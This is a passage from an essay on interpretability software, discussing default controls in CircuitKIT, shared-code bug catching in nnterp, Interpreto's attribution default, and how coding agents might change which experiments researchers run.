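CircuitKIT comes closest to covering the full list, but users can request any subset of its six checks. The sample summary in Seth and colleagues' paper shows only patching and ablation, without the random circuits. A control that users have to request is likely to be used rarely, as BERT's head mask was.

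### The case for shared defaults

More controls and baselines mean more numbers on the screen, and it is reasonable to object that newcomers need somewhere to start and that a field can compare results only if people measure things in the same way. Good evidence supports the second point. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different choice of ablation method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. When every research group builds its own choice into its code, nobody can tell whether two papers have conflicting findings about the model or only used different settings.

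Shared code also catches errors. A 2025 update to the Hugging Face library changed how Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp runs tests whenever it loads a model, including one that checks whether interventions affect the output, and these tests caught the problem on the first day.

But a default also spreads a method's weaknesses. Interpreto multiplies gradients by the input by default, and Poché and colleagues cite a formal justification for this. When Bastings and colleagues planted clues in text and tested methods on BERT, a version of this method found the right words much less often than the gradient's length alone. Interpreto's default may do better, because results also depend on how the software reduces the product to one score. Most users will never find out how well it does, because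 they will see only one set of highlighted words.

The objection therefore supports choosing defaults carefully over leaving everything to the user, but it doesn't justify reporting a single number. Across six models and two tasks, CircuitKIT's patching scores ranged only from 0.91 to 1.00, while its ablation scores for the same circuits ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. A shared default that reports both scores, along with scores for a random circuit, would be just as comparable between papers and only slightly harder to read.

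Standard tasks are a harder problem to fix. Having everyone study the same sentences makes methods comparable, but it also narrows the field. CircuitKIT's checklist, which grades new datasets green, yellow or red before any heavy computation starts, at least lowers the risk of moving beyond the standard sentences about Mary and John.

### Coding agents

Packaged tools are influential because the alternative is to write code. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, reduce that work for everyone. Whether an analysis takes 17 statements or 35 matters little to someone who doesn't have to type them. A linguist who can't program could ask in plain English whether BERT needs a certain attention head to choose *are* over *is*, and get an ablation over a thousand sentences instead of a picture of one sentence.

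That would make researchers less likely to default to packaged displays, but perhaps by less than one might expect, because users also have to know that an experiment is possible and worth doing, as with BERT's head mask. An agent could help by suggesting the experiment unprompted. It could equally reproduce existing habits, since much of the public code it can learn from uses familiar libraries on familiar tasks.

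Checking the results becomes more important as custom code takes less effort to write. A one-off script has no test suite unless somebody asks for one, and the bug that Dumas describes produced no error message. Poché and colleagues used suggestions from language models while developing Interpreto, but a developer reviewed all the generated code by hand, and reviewers checked it again before it entered the library. A researcher with a deadline may be less careful with a script that only she will run.

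There is still little evidence of how agents affect research questions, and it is indirect. Seth and colleagues released CircuitKIT in July 2026, and Bayat Makou and colleagues released Murano a month later, both to save researchers from having to connect incompatible libraries. Experienced teams evidently still thought packages were worth building even though agents could write much of that connecting code. But builders' expectations don't predict users' behaviour any better now than they did in 2019.

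Researchers could fairly easily test whether a packaged tool influences which questions people choose. They could give participants the same model and an open brief, assign some of them an agent, some a packaged tool and some both, and record which questions they choose before anyone sees a result. If the tool influences that choice, participants who have only the tool should choose questions that fit its display more often than those who have only the agent. The group with both would show whether a good display still influences people when they don't need it to save work.
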